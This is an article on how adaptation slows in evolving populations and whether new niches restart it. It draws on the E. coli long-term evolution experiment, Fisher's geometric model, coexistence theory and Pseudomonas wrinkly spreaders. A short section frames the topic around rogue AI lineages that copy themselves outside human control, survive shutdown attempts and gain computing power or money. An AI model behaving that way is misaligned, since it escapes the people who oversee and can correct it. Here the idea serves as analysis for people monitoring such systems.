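# Ecological Diversification and New Niches as a Way Out of Slowing Adaptation, in Microbes and in Self-Replicating AI

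## How adaptation slows, and what a new niche could change

Ecological diversification is the splitting of one population into several types with different ways of life. Biologists study it in finches, lake fish and laboratory bacteria, which can pass through 500 generations in eleven weeks. Populations that evolve in an unchanging environment usually adapt fast at first and then ever more slowly. Some of them also diversify, and each type keeps evolving. Whether a new way of life rescues a population from its slowdown depends a good deal on what "rescue" means.

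### Mutation, selection and sweeps

*Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common gut bacterium, reproduces by dividing in two. Each daughter cell inherits a copy of the whole genome, with occasional copying errors called mutations. Most mutations are harmful or have no noticeable effect. A few raise fitness, which means reproductive success relative to a stated competitor in a stated environment. Cells with such a mutation leave more descendants, so their share of the population grows, a process called natural selection.

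Chance also affects which mutations spread. Every new mutation starts in a single cell, which can die before it multiplies. Random changes in how common a mutation is are called genetic drift, which is strongest in small populations. McDonald (2019) writes in the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* that selection is ineffective on any advantage smaller than one divided by the population size. In a flask with millions of cells, selection can therefore act on very slight advantages.

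A selective sweep is the spread of a beneficial mutation until all members of a population carry it. The larger the advantage, the faster the sweep. A mutant that starts as one cell among five million and doubles 10 per cent more often than its neighbours needs about 220 generations to make up half the population. With an advantage of 1 per cent, it needs ten times as long. In a population without sex, the mutant's descendants keep its whole genome, so harmless mutations in the same cell spread along with the useful one. Useful mutations that arise in two different cells cannot combine. Their lineages compete and one usually drives out the other, a process biologists call clonal interference.

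Fitness gains shrink for at least two reasons. Mutations with large benefits usually outcompete others and spread early, and a population that already carries them cannot gain from them again. A given mutation also tends to help a well-adapted cell less than a poorly adapted one, which biologists call diminishing-returns epistasis. Researchers have shown this by engineering the same mutations into strains of low and high fitness, and McDonald cites such results for yeast and two species of bacteria.

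The slowing of adaptation does not by itself reveal its cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared several models with data from 50,000 generations of *E. coli* and found that the slowdown did little to distinguish among them, including models in which mutations do not interact directly. Measuring the effects of individual mutations gives better evidence. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024) reports the effects of inserting DNA into every gene of lineages that span the same 50,000 generations. The share of harmful insertions changed little, but beneficial ones became much rarer. Insertions tend to disrupt a gene outright, so the method misses subtler changes that may matter later in adaptation, but one large source of improvement had clearly begun to run out.

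In the resulting pattern, called diminishing-returns adaptation, each further stretch of evolution in one environment adds less fitness than the last. This is not yet a plateau, a period in which fitness rises little or not at all.

### Twelve flasks since 1988

The longest laboratory record of the pattern comes from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which the biologist Richard Lenski began in February 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, all from one recent ancestor. *Daily Transfers, Archiving Populations, and Measuring Fitness in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Barrick, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes the daily routine, in which a researcher moves 1 per cent of each culture, a tenth of a millilitre, into a flask of fresh medium where a little glucose is the limiting food. Each population then regrows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations.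 Lenski kept the glucose low partly to make it less likely that the bacteria would evolve ways of living off one another. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, the team freezes a sample of each population, so that researchers can later revive an ancestor and compete it against its descendants. The populations had reached 82,000 generations when the experiment resumed at Michigan State University in September 2025, according to *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025).

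To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain, often the ancestor, and let the two compete for the same glucose. Six of the twelve populations descend from cells that can use the sugar arabinose, and six from cells that cannot. This difference has no effect in the flasks, but on an indicator plate one kind forms white colonies and the other red, so researchers can count both competitors before and after the competition. Fitness is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the reference strain's. At a fitness of 1.7, if the mixture starts half and half and regrows a hundredfold, the evolved cells increase about 180-fold in a day and the ancestor about 21-fold.

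Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested whether the rise had a ceiling. An earlier analysis had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One was a power law,

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950,

where w is mean fitness relative to the ancestor and t is time in generations. This curve gives a fitness of about 1.46 after 10,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000. The first 10,000 generations thus brought a gain of some 46 per cent, and the sixth 10,000 less than 2 per cent. Yet the curve never flattens completely. Once the early generations are past, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.24, and the populations would reach twice the ancestor's fitness after some 286,000 generations, well over a century of daily transfers. The rival curve, a hyperbola, levels off at 1.70.

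The team then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. All nine had gained fitness between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, by 5.1 per cent on average. The power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the hyperbola 1.3 per cent. Fitness was still rising at the last measurement, so adaptation in the LTEE had slowed but not reached a plateau. Sixty thousand generations of data cannot rule out a ceiling at some higher fitness.

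An evolved population can have higher relative fitness than its ancestor without doing better in every respect when it grows alone. *The stagnation paradox* corrects a common misreading on this point: grown separately, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor, though larger ones. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated the LTEE results per daily cycle instead of per generation. Both measures showed a slowing, unbounded rise in fitness, but they ranked the twelve populations differently. A claim that one lineage has out-evolved another is therefore less well supported than a claim about the overall trend.

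Adaptation also slows in systems other than *E. coli*. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* reports that adaptability declined in yeast in two environments. Wiser (2015) found the same power law in Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete.

### Niches, and the types that fill them

A niche is a way of living in an environment, defined by the resources, places or times that a type uses. Even an LTEE flask has more than one. Cells stop growing five or six hours after each transfer, so the niches include growing fast on fresh glucose and surviving without glucose until the next transfer. An ecotype is a heritable type within a population that is adapted to its own niche and can coexist with the other types. One LTEE population has long contained two ecotypes, which researchers tell apart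 by their large and small colonies.

An ecological opportunity is a niche that a population could reach and that no effective competitor holds. The LTEE medium contains citrate, which bacteria can in principle eat, but for about 30,000 generations none of the twelve populations grew on it. An adaptive radiation is the rapid split of one lineage into several types adapted to different niches. The textbook example is the Galápagos finches, whose beaks are suited to different foods.

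Trade-offs make it harder for a single superior type to take over every niche. A trade-off is a change that improves performance in one niche and worsens it in another, as when a mutation protects a bacterium from an antibiotic but slows its growth where there is no antibiotic. Such drawbacks are common but not universal; McDonald notes that some resistance mutations have none. For types to coexist, something must also stop the currently fitter type from crowding out the rest. Negative frequency dependence, in which a type does better when it is rare than when it is common, can do this. For example, if one type feeds on another's waste product, each feeder has plenty of food at first, but as feeders multiply, food runs short and their share of the population falls back.

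That example also shows how a population can create niches that the experimenter never supplied. As bacteria evolve, they change what they consume and excrete, which alters the conditions for the next round of selection. McDonald suggests that this feedback could be one mechanism driving the continuous evolution in long-running experiments. This is plausible because a new niche shifts the optimum towards which selection pushes a population, so mutations that had no value before may become useful. But "continuous evolution" is a loose phrase, and the evidence for it can be of quite different kinds.

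### Three meanings of a restart

"Restarted adaptation" can mean that fitness rises faster than before, that new kinds of mutation become beneficial, or that sweeps continue although fitness gains are small. A population can show one of these without the others. For example, a new niche might make new kinds of mutation beneficial while fitness keeps rising only at the old pace.

To show that a new niche speeds up adaptation, researchers need repeated competitions against the same reference strain in the same environment, from before and after the niche opened, and comparison populations that never entered it. *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations* reports something close to this speed-up. Six lineages evolved for about 1,000 generations in a medium supplemented with oleic acid vesicles, which are tiny fatty sacs. Their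 growth improved for 500 generations and then largely levelled off. After the researchers returned them to glucose, all six improved rapidly again. But the bacteria did not make the move themselves, and the two periods of improvement took place on different foods. The rapid improvement after the change may mainly reflect how poorly suited the lineages were to glucose when they returned to it.

Fitness can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to niches. One LTEE population gained less than 1 per cent in fitness between 40,000 and 50,000 generations and about 5 per cent over the next 10,000, and Lenski and colleagues found no increase in its mutation rate to explain the jump. The three fittest of the nine populations were others, with mutation rates about a hundred times the ancestral rate. The choice of competitor can also hide a real change. A mutation that helps a cell compete against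 its present neighbours does not necessarily help it against a distant ancestor, so progress inside a new niche may leave the standard fitness curve flat. Lenski and colleagues excluded the citrate-using population, the extreme case, because its new ecology made the usual fitness test inappropriate.

Finding out whether new kinds of mutation have become beneficial requires surveying many mutations, both in the type that entered the niche and in its ancestor. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *The Changing Distribution of Fitness Effects* describes how two teams surveyed LTEE strains. They built large libraries of mutants, each with a piece of mobile DNA inserted at a known site, grew them together in the LTEE environment and tracked each mutant's frequency. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* applied the approach to the large- and small-colony ecotypes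 and their ancestor, and found that the effects of losing a gene depended on both the strain's own genome and the mix of types around it. Couce et al. found that which mutations were beneficial changed profoundly over 15,000 generations even in a constant environment, so a difference between ancestor and descendant counts as an effect of the new niche only if it exceeds the change in a lineage that stayed in the old niche over the same period.

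Continuing sweeps are the easiest of the three to observe. Researchers sequence frozen samples and look for mutations that go from rare to dominant. In a population with several ecotypes, they must sort the genomes by clade (all the descendants of one ancestor within the population), because a mutation can take over one ecotype without ever spreading to the others. *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors* describes the rate of genetic change in the LTEE as rapid and almost steady, despite the decline in fitness gains.

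*Ara+3: The Red Scare* (Morton, 2024) describes an apparent sweep in progress in a population that should form white colonies. At 80,000 generations, one colony in about a hundred on a plate was red. At 80,500 generations, red and white were about equal, and at 80,767 all 54 colonies were red. Sequencing traced the colour to a mutation that is neutral in the flask, so it presumably spread alongside a beneficial mutation, which Morton had not yet identified. As far as anyone knows, the sweep did not require a new niche. A sweep in a diversified population is therefore weak evidence that diversification caused it.

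### Why ask this about AI

A rogue AI lineage is a line of AI systems that run and copy themselves outside human control and pass their differences on to their copies. These heritable differences might be in a model's weights, instructions or tools. If some variants obtain more computing power or survive shutdown attempts more often, selection can act on them much as it acts on bacteria. Such a lineage might exhaust the easy improvements in its first setting and adapt more slowly. It might then move to another kind of host computer, find a way to earn money, or take up a social role that leads people to keep it running. People monitoring such systems would want to know whether a slowdown will last or will end when the lineage reaches a new niche.

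## Theory: when a new niche supplies new beneficial mutations

### Distance from the optimum

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a model of adaptation, now known as Fisher's geometric model. It represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait that affects fitness, such as cell size or the speed of sugar uptake. One point in that space is the optimum for the organism's niche, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism's point some distance in a random direction, and is beneficial if the point ends up nearer the optimum.

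Suppose the organism starts at distance d and the mutation has size r. Write c for how directly the shift points at the optimum, from 1 (straight at it) through 0 (sideways) to −1 (straight away). By the law of cosines, the squared distance afterwards is d² − 2drc + r². This is smaller than d² only if c is greater than r/(2d). Sideways shifts therefore do harm, and a large mutation has to point more directly at the optimum than a small one. With n traits, c varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, and for large n its distribution is close to the normal bell curve. The chance that a random mutation helps is then about

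1 − Φ(x), with x = r√n/(2d),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

For an organism with 25 traits and mutations of size 0.2, x is 0.5 at distance 1 from the optimum, and nearly a third of the mutations help. At distance 0.2, x is 2.5 and about six in a thousand help. The bell curve slightly overestimates the second figure, which is actually nearer five in a thousand. The last column below uses the common assumption that fitness is proportional to e^(−d²/2).

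| Distance to optimum | x | Chance that a mutation of size 0.2 helps | Fitness still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.006 | 2% |

Smaller mutations remain useful closer to the optimum. At distance 0.2, a mutation of size 0.04 still has a 0.31 chance of helping. But with this fitness function, a step one-fifth as long, starting one-fifth as far from the optimum, gains only about a twenty-fifth as much fitness. Such mutations sweep slowly, and most die out by chance while they are rare. The geometry also produces diminishing-returns epistasis, since the same helpful shift adds less fitness to an organism already close to the optimum.

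Suppose some cells from the well-adapted population reach a second niche, whose optimum is at distance 1 from them. A mutation of size 0.2 again has a 0.31 chance of helping, about fifty times the chance in the old niche, and the cells can increase their fitness by up to 65 per cent instead of 2. The mutation rate and the range of mutations are unchanged, but different mutations are now beneficial. However, the newcomers start with only about 61 per cent of the fitness of a perfectly adapted type, so much of the burst of adaptation is recovery from a poor start.

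Real fitness landscapes probably have many peaks. In *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, Mahadevan and the physicist Daniel Fisher (2024) describe evolution on such landscapes when the environment is static. Evolution still slows as a population approaches a local peak. With many traits, however, the population may first spend a long time around saddles, where fitness rises in some directions and falls in others. The slowdown can therefore take far longer than the single-peak model suggests.

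### When two types can coexist

A population that reaches a new niche may abandon the old one. It diversifies only if the old and new types both persist, which requires each to increase when it is rare and the other is common.

Theorists express this through invasion fitness, which Doebeli and Ispolatov (2017), in *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces*, define as the growth rate per individual of a rare mutant among residents at their equilibrium numbers. For a resident type x and a rare type y it is

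f(x, y) = 1 − α(x, y)K(x)/K(y).

K(x) is the number of individuals of type x that the environment supports when x lives alone. The term α(x, y) measures how strongly an individual of type x competes with one of type y, and it equals 1 between members of the same type. Both types persist if f(x, y) and f(y, x) are both positive, a condition called mutual invasibility.

If each type competes with the other only 0.8 times as strongly as with its own kind, the condition holds as long as K(x)/K(y) lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Partly separate niches therefore let the two types coexist even when one would be up to a quarter more numerous on its own. If they compete with each other as strongly as with their own kind, the range shrinks to a single value, and any difference in K lets the type with the larger K drive out the other.

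The condition covers only the two types already present. A later mutant might do well in both niches and replace both types. Trade-offs usually prevent this. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* explains that without them, a single generalist could sweep the population. In Fisher's geometry, a trade-off means that the two optima lie in different directions from the organism. If they lie on opposite sides of it, no mutation can bring it closer to both. If they lie at right angles, each at distance 1, a mutation of size 0.2 has a 0.31 chance of helping in each niche, so about one in ten helps in both (0.31 × 0.31). A generalist can then adapt somewhat to both niches before their demands conflict.

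Cross-feeding, in which one type eats what another excretes, makes the need for trade-offs especially clear. Suppose a fast-growing strain consumes all the glucose and excretes acetate, which a slower strain eats. If the fast strain can eat acetate as well as the slow strain can once the glucose has gone, its share of the population will rise in every growth cycle until the slow strain disappears. Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, argue that two constraints on *E. coli* prevent this. Faster-growing cells must excrete more acetate, because fermentation requires less protein than respiration to supply the same energy. They also take longer to switch from glucose to acetate.

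When Huang and colleagues simulated the LTEE with both constraints, every random combination of starting strains converged on the same pair. One strain grew fast and excreted acetate, while the other grew more slowly and switched to acetate sooner. They argue that a single trade-off between fast growth and surviving starvation would not have been enough, because one strain with the best compromise could have taken over. Their conclusion assumes that evolution cannot easily remove the constraints. They trace both to basic features of metabolism, which makes this assumption plausible for *E. coli* but does not guarantee it for other organisms. According to *Evolution of diversity in metabolic strategies*, earlier predictions that very many species could share a few resources depend crucially on the exact shape of the trade-off.

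### Niches that the residents create

Acetate is an example of niche construction, in which organisms change their environment and therefore what selection favours. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon from fast ecological and slow evolutionary-environmental timescales* (2026) mathematically models an environment that changes at the same pace as the population evolves. As the dominant type alters its surroundings, the growth rates of rare types change. Each rare type gradually shrinks to extinction or grows until it becomes dominant and alters the environment again.

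A by-product alone may not support a lasting niche. Rocabert, Knibbe and colleagues (2017), in *Beware batch culture*, tested this with Evo2Sim, a computer model of bacteria-like organisms on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each organism's genome encodes pumps, which bring numbered chemicals into the cell, and enzymes, which convert them into other chemicals. Chemicals with prime numbers count as essential, and when a square is empty, the neighbouring organism that has accumulated the most of them divides into it. The only food supplied from outside is chemical 10, which is not prime, so every organism depends on some conversion. Organisms release by-products, mostly when they die, and others can evolve pumps to use them.

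The team ran twelve populations in each of two environments for about 50,000 generations. In the periodic environment, food came in bursts, as in the LTEE. About every seven generations, the program removed everything dissolved in the medium and added fresh chemical 10. In the continuous environment, modelled on a chemostat (a vessel with a steady flow of fresh medium), food trickled in and all dissolved chemicals slowly broke down.

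Organisms that lived only on by-products soon appeared in both environments, but they quickly vanished in all twelve continuous runs. In five of the twelve periodic runs, the population split into two lasting ecotypes, one that ate the supplied food and one that lived on by-products. Rocabert and colleagues attribute the difference to the two seasons that each refresh sets up. Supplied food is plentiful at first, and then by-products fill the medium as the organisms consume that food. The regularity of the seasons also matters. When the team refreshed the medium at random intervals, the lineages' common ancestor lived only about 12,000 time-steps back on average, compared with 71,000 under regular refreshes.

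In competitions where by-product eaters started at 10 to 90 per cent of the population, they generally gained ground when rare and lost it when common. Researchers have measured the same pattern in the two LTEE ecotypes. In the five split populations, the lineages separated a few hundred generations before the by-product eaters lost the pump for the supplied food, so complete specialization resulted from the split rather than causing it.

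The team then moved the five pairs into the continuous environment. Pairs taken soon after the split survived in 6 per cent of trials, while pairs that had evolved together to the end of the runs survived in half. In one of the older pairs, studied in detail, the by-product eaters died out whenever the other ecotype stopped making a chemical they ate. Residents that create a niche can therefore eliminate it as they adapt.

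The simulated populations had about a thousand members, far fewer than an LTEE flask, and real *E. coli* have maintained cross-feeding in chemostats for hundreds of generations. The simulations suggest that cross-feeding pairs would eventually fail, but no chemostat experiment had run long enough to test this. In the five split populations, beneficial mutations swept through each ecotype separately, which is the third meaning of a restart. The simulations offer less support for the first meaning, because mean scores were of the same order in both environments even though only the periodic one maintained two ecotypes.

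### Why adaptation can also limit diversity

Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues (2007) point out in *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms* that residents may fill niches as well as create them. Residents can also drive newcomers out of niches through general improvements. Good, Martis and Hallatschek (2018) modelled this process for foods that can replace one another, in *Adaptation limits ecological diversification and promotes ecological tinkering during the competition for substitutable resources*. In their model, some mutations shift a cell's effort from one food to another, while others raise its overall growth rate.

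Newly separated types usually differ little, so an ordinary beneficial mutation that helps one of them on every food can end the split. Suppose two foods are supplied equally, and a resident type divides its uptake between them 45:55 while a rare type divides its uptake 55:45. The resident depletes its preferred food more, which leaves more of the other food for the rare type. If both have the same total uptake capacity, the rare type's growth relative to the resident's is the average of 55/45 and 45/55, or about 1.02. The resident can therefore exclude the rare type if its total capacity is about 2 per cent higher. If the types divided their uptake 30:70 and 70:30, the resident would need a lead of about 38 per cent.

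Good, Martis and Hallatschek found that the two kinds of mutation lead to a "diversification–selection balance". New ecotypes keep arising, but general improvements keep eliminating them, so the number of ecotypes can stay below what the resources could support. More adaptation therefore does not necessarily bring more diversity. Evolution in their model continues even when every niche is occupied, because differences in general fitness create selection to move effort towards foods with weaker competition.

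*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks in the human gut microbiome* explains that a less fit species of gut bacteria benefits from mutations that make its diet less like its stronger competitor's, even though these mutations generally make the species less abundant. Beneficial mutations can therefore keep sweeping through a species that is in decline.

The balance also depends on how smoothly diets can evolve. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in high dimensions*, Martis reports that the original model settles into a state dominated by generalists. That state can break down when there are many resources and some combinations of them work slightly better or worse than a smooth trade-off would predict. It then takes a long time for a general improvement to arise and set off a rapid rearrangement of diets. On a graph, this might look like a new niche opening, even though no new resource has appeared.

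### Slowing as niches fill

Filling the available niches can slow evolution. Doebeli and Ispolatov simulated types that compete most strongly with others like themselves and live in an environment that supports some trait values better than others. The program regularly split existing types in two, and the halves either diverged or merged again. The researchers capped the number of types to compare evolution at different levels of diversity.

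With three traits, one example community had room for about 30 types. When the researchers capped it at 12, the types kept moving irregularly through trait space. When they let it fill, traits changed about one sixtieth as fast on average. Across many runs, speed fell roughly exponentially as diversity rose, which the researchers could not explain mechanistically. Continued change was most likely at intermediate diversity, because a few competing types disturb one another while a full set stabilize one another.

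The number of types that could coexist grew exponentially with the number of traits. Doebeli and Ispolatov therefore suggest that a new trait, such as one created by gene duplication, could start a new burst of diversification that lasts until the enlarged space fills. They point to bursts in the history of birds and sea urchins that other researchers linked to flight and new feeding techniques. Their main simulations kept the number of traits fixed within each run, so the claim that a new trait would start another burst is an extrapolation. They also measured the speed of trait change, which may differ from the rate at which fitness rises relative to an ancestor.

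A population can fail to reach vacant niches. *Diversification under Global Competition* (Kessler and Shnerb, 2026) models types that occupy different niches according to their traits but all share a limiting resource, much as trees with different nutrient needs compete for water. If a type can reproduce at any density, however low, the population spreads through trait space forever and becomes ever thinner. If reproduction requires even a tiny minimum density, the spread can stop. The range of occupied niches is then proportional to that minimum density raised to the power −2/3, so one-eighth the minimum density permits four times the range.

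A population of discrete individuals has such a threshold automatically, since a niche can't hold a fraction of an individual. Kessler and Shnerb simulated this case as well and found that the effective threshold is inversely proportional to population size and to the square root of the mutation rate. An eightfold larger population should therefore occupy about four times as many niches. The occupied niches formed scattered, shifting clusters instead of the continuous band in the simpler equations, but their number followed nearly the same rule.

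In some ecological models, evolution can continue without slowing. Mahadevan and Fisher modeled communities of strains competing for many resources and added new strains one at a time. After an initial period, the communities entered a phase that the researchers call "Red Queen," in which strains kept replacing one another and newcomers kept succeeding at the same rate. Biologists often use that name for arms races between hosts and pathogens, but these models contain no pathogens. The optimum keeps moving because each successful newcomer changes the conditions for all the other strains.

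The outcome depends on asymmetry, meaning that one strain's effect on another differs from the reverse effect, as when two strains use the same food with different efficiency. In the resource models, any degree of asymmetry was enough to produce the Red Queen phase. In a related model, where strains affected one another directly and the asymmetry was weak, evolution kept slowing and a few long-lived strains came to hold much of the population. Mahadevan and Fisher call this the "oligarch" phase. The Red Queen phase is evidence that sweeps can continue indefinitely, but it is not evidence that adaptation can accelerate, because a community in that phase does not necessarily grow fitter against a distant ancestor.

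### A temporary burst

In the models, if the new optimum does not move, adaptation speeds up and then slows again. In the worked example, the share of mutations that are beneficial rises from 0.006 to 0.31, falls to 0.16 once the newcomers have covered half the distance to the new optimum, and returns to 0.006 when they are 0.2 away from it. A more distant optimum leaves more fitness to gain and makes more large mutations beneficial.

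Population size determines how quickly the newcomers can use this supply. If 1 per cent of all cells live in the new niche and the rest in the old one, the new niche produces only about half as many helpful mutations of size 0.2 per generation, even though each mutation of that size is fifty times as likely to help there. The two niches produce equal numbers when the new one holds about 2 per cent of the cells. Helpful mutations also bring larger gains in the new niche, so a larger share of them survive their first few generations. Still, a very small population may adapt slowly because few mutations arise in it, and it can die out by chance before a helpful one appears.

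Distance also makes a new niche harder to enter. Suppose a perfectly adapted cell in the empty niche would leave 1.5 surviving descendants per generation. With the fitness function used above, a cell at distance 0.8 leaves about 1.09, so its lineage grows and can start to adapt. A cell at distance 1 leaves only 0.91, so its lineage dies out, just as a line of software copies would shrink if they could not pay for their own replacement. The niche that would supply the most beneficial mutations may therefore be unreachable until a mutation, often one with no obvious value in the old niche, brings the population close enough to survive there.

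The burst should be easiest to detect in the new niche, by competing later generations against the first cells that settled there. The later generations could even lose fitness in the old environment if their new adaptations carry a trade-off.

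## Pseudomonas fluorescens in still and shaken tubes

Bacteria in a still tube of broth soon face different conditions at the top and the bottom, because oxygen enters through the surface. Shaking the tube evens out these conditions, which removes niches without changing the food. In 1998 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano, then at the University of Oxford, published an experiment that used this contrast to test whether ecological opportunity makes a population diversify.

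The experiments used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that lives in soil and on plants. The strain, SBW25, came from the leaf of a sugar beet grown near Oxford in 1989. Rainey had noticed in the 1980s how readily *Pseudomonas* diversifies in still broth. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Origin and maintenance of diversity*, a visit from Richard Lenski helped him see this as a miniature adaptive radiation. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* (Steenackers, Parijs and colleagues, 2016) describes the still tube as the standard laboratory model of adaptive radiation.

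### One clone, two kinds of tube

Rainey and Travisano started every population from a single ancestral cell, in 6 ml of rich broth in a 25 ml vial kept at 28 °C. They left some vials standing and shook others. Each day they removed three vials of each kind from the experiment, spread samples on agar plates, and sorted at least 100 colonies per vial by shape. Colony shape was a convenient label because it is heritable and matches the part of the vial where each type lives.

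The ancestor forms round, smooth colonies. By day 3 the still populations had diversified extensively, and they stayed diverse until the experiment ended on day 10. Three types came to dominate every still vial: the smooth type; the "wrinkly spreader", whose colonies are flat and wrinkled; and the "fuzzy spreader", whose colonies are large with ragged edges. Their proportions rose and fell in much the same way in each vial. Every colony from the shaken vials was smooth.

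To put a number on diversity, Rainey and Travisano used the Shannon–Weaver index,

H = (N log N − Σ nᵢ log nᵢ)/N,

where N is the number of colonies and nᵢ the number of type i. H is zero when all colonies look alike, and it equals log 3 when three types are equally common. It rose quickly in the still vials and stayed at zero in the shaken ones.

The contrast between still and shaken tubes may be less absolute. *A Mechanistic Explanation Linking Adaptive Mutation, Niche Change, and Fitness Advantage* (Spiers, 2014) reports that wrinkly spreaders also appear in shaken vials, where they might make up about 10 per cent of the population after five days, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in still ones. If a tenth of the shaken cells in the 1998 experiment had been wrinkly, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 colonies would have been less than 1 in 30,000. Sample size therefore can't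 explain the disagreement, though differences in the vials or the shaking might. In both accounts, wrinkly spreaders do much better in still broth.

The diversity seen over ten days could still have been temporary, with several beneficial mutants spreading at once before one took over. Rainey and Travisano tested this by letting ten new populations diversify in still vials for a week. They then moved about 40,000 cells from each population into a fresh still vial and the same number into a shaken one. They kept both sets going for two more weeks, transferring them to fresh broth between the two weeks.

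The still populations remained highly diverse, while the shaken ones quickly lost their diversity. Both sets started from equally large samples, so accidental losses during transfer cannot explain the difference. Selection must have removed the variants once shaking eliminated the separate niches. Populations that had been shaken for a week became diverse again when returned to still vials.

In still vials a hundredth as large, the populations diversified far less predictably, which Rainey and Travisano attributed to the smaller number of mutants. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. A normal vial holds about ten billion cells, and Spiers gives a mutation rate of about one in ten million per cell per generation. If that rate applies to wrinkly mutations, a population that grows to full size produces about a thousand of them. A population a hundredth the size produces about ten,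 so chance largely determines which kinds arise early enough to matter.

### Why no type takes over

To find out why the types persisted together, Rainey and Travisano tested whether each type, when rare, could invade each of the others. They used the ancestor as the smooth type, along with 24 wrinkly and 24 fuzzy isolates that had evolved independently. Each competition began with about one rare cell per hundred common ones and ran for seven days in still broth.

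The common type could produce new mutants that looked like the invader. The researchers therefore marked one competitor by deleting a gene needed to make the vitamin pantothenate. The deletion had no detectable effect on fitness in the vials, and it let them tell the invader's descendants from newly evolved lookalikes.

The rare type invaded in five of the six combinations. Wrinkly spreaders invading a smooth population had a median fitness of 1.46, and smooth cells invading a wrinkly population had a median fitness of 1.66, which means the rare type grew roughly 46% faster than the common one in the first case and 66% faster in the second. Fuzzy spreaders failed to invade a population of wrinkly spreaders, where their median fitness was zero because they did not multiply.

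The smooth type can thus coexist with either of the others, but wrinkly spreaders should eliminate fuzzy ones when only those two are present. Fuzzy spreaders still persisted in vials that contained all three types. Rainey and Travisano suspected that fuzzy spreaders survived because of the balance between smooth and wrinkly cells, but could not say what advantage the fuzzy type had.

### Oxygen and the surface

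Some of the vial's niches form only after the bacteria begin to grow. Spiers describes how the founding cells use up oxygen faster than it can diffuse in from the air. Within three hours, only the top 0.2 mm of the broth is rich in oxygen, and the 16 mm or so below has almost none. The broth still contains plenty of food, so oxygen limits growth. Through this niche construction, the founders have made a thin surface layer, little more than 1 per cent of the depth, far more valuable than the rest.

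Wrinkly spreaders stick to one another and to the glass, and form a mat across the oxygen-rich surface of the broth. Smooth cells live in the broth below and cannot stay near the surface for long. When wrinkly spreaders grow alone, the mat covers the surface within twelve hours and thickens to as much as 1.5 mm over the next few days. Eventually it becomes too heavy, breaks and sinks. Rainey and Travisano considered this one reason why wrinkly spreaders lose their advantage when they are common.

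Forming a mat involves a strong trade-off. Relative to types that form no mat, Spiers puts the fitness of wrinkly spreaders at 1.5 to 2.5 in still vials, but only about 0.3 to 1.0 in shaken vials and 0.15 on agar plates. Shaking spreads oxygen through the broth, so cells that use resources to stick together gain little or nothing by doing so.

Kuśmierska and Spiers (2016), in *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters*, tested the role of oxygen by covering the broth with mineral oil, through which oxygen diffuses slowly. In cultures that started with equal numbers of wrinkly and smooth cells, 20 to 40 mm of oil raised the fitness of wrinkly spreaders by up to 10 per cent, even though their mats became weaker. In an earlier experiment with hardly any oxygen, the fitness of wrinkly spreaders had fallen from 1.23 to 0.12, so growing at the surface is most advantageous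 when oxygen is scarce but still reaches the broth.

The size of the niche had little effect on the fitness of wrinkly spreaders. Cutting the surface area to a third, with the same volume of broth, lowered their fitness by only about 6 per cent. Varying the volume from 2.5 to 15 ml under a surface of fixed size had no detectable effect. Kuśmierska and Spiers conclude that wrinkly spreaders succeed largely by intercepting oxygen before it reaches their competitors.

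Kuśmierska and Spiers were surprised that the extra broth did not favour the smooth type or a mutant adapted to low oxygen. The deep broth contains food and few effective competitors, but nothing evolved to exploit it. The likely explanation, which they consider unproven, is that SBW25 needs oxygen to grow. If it does, the deep broth is vacant but not an ecological opportunity for this bacterium, because no mutation available to it would let it live there.

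### How one mutation makes a mat

A single mutation can turn a smooth cell into a wrinkly spreader. The change works through cyclic-di-GMP, a small molecule that bacteria use as an internal signal. High levels generally make them settle and stick, while low levels make them swim. SBW25 has 39 genes that appear to encode enzymes that make cyclic-di-GMP, and other proteins normally limit the activity of these enzymes.

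The best-studied case involves the enzyme WspR. In the ancestor, the proteins WspC and WspF have opposite effects on a sensor that switches WspR on and off. A mutation that disables WspF leaves WspR switched on, so the cell makes too much cyclic-di-GMP, the signal that activates its machinery for making cellulose. Cellulose fibres and a sticky attachment factor bind the cells into a mat. Spiers reports that researchers confirmed the cause by exchanging genes. The ancestor became wrinkly when they gave it a mutated *wspF* gene, and a wrinkly spreader became smooth when they restored the normal one.

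The ancestor could already make cellulose. Spiers cites experiments in which strains with working cellulose genes were fitter on sugar beet seedlings than strains without them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cellulose and surfaces* adds that the ancestor makes some cellulose where still broth meets the air. It forms a thin film there, which collapses within hours as colonies on it grow too heavy. The wrinkly mutation makes this temporary response permanent. The population could enter the new niche in one step because it already had nearly everything it needed to live there.

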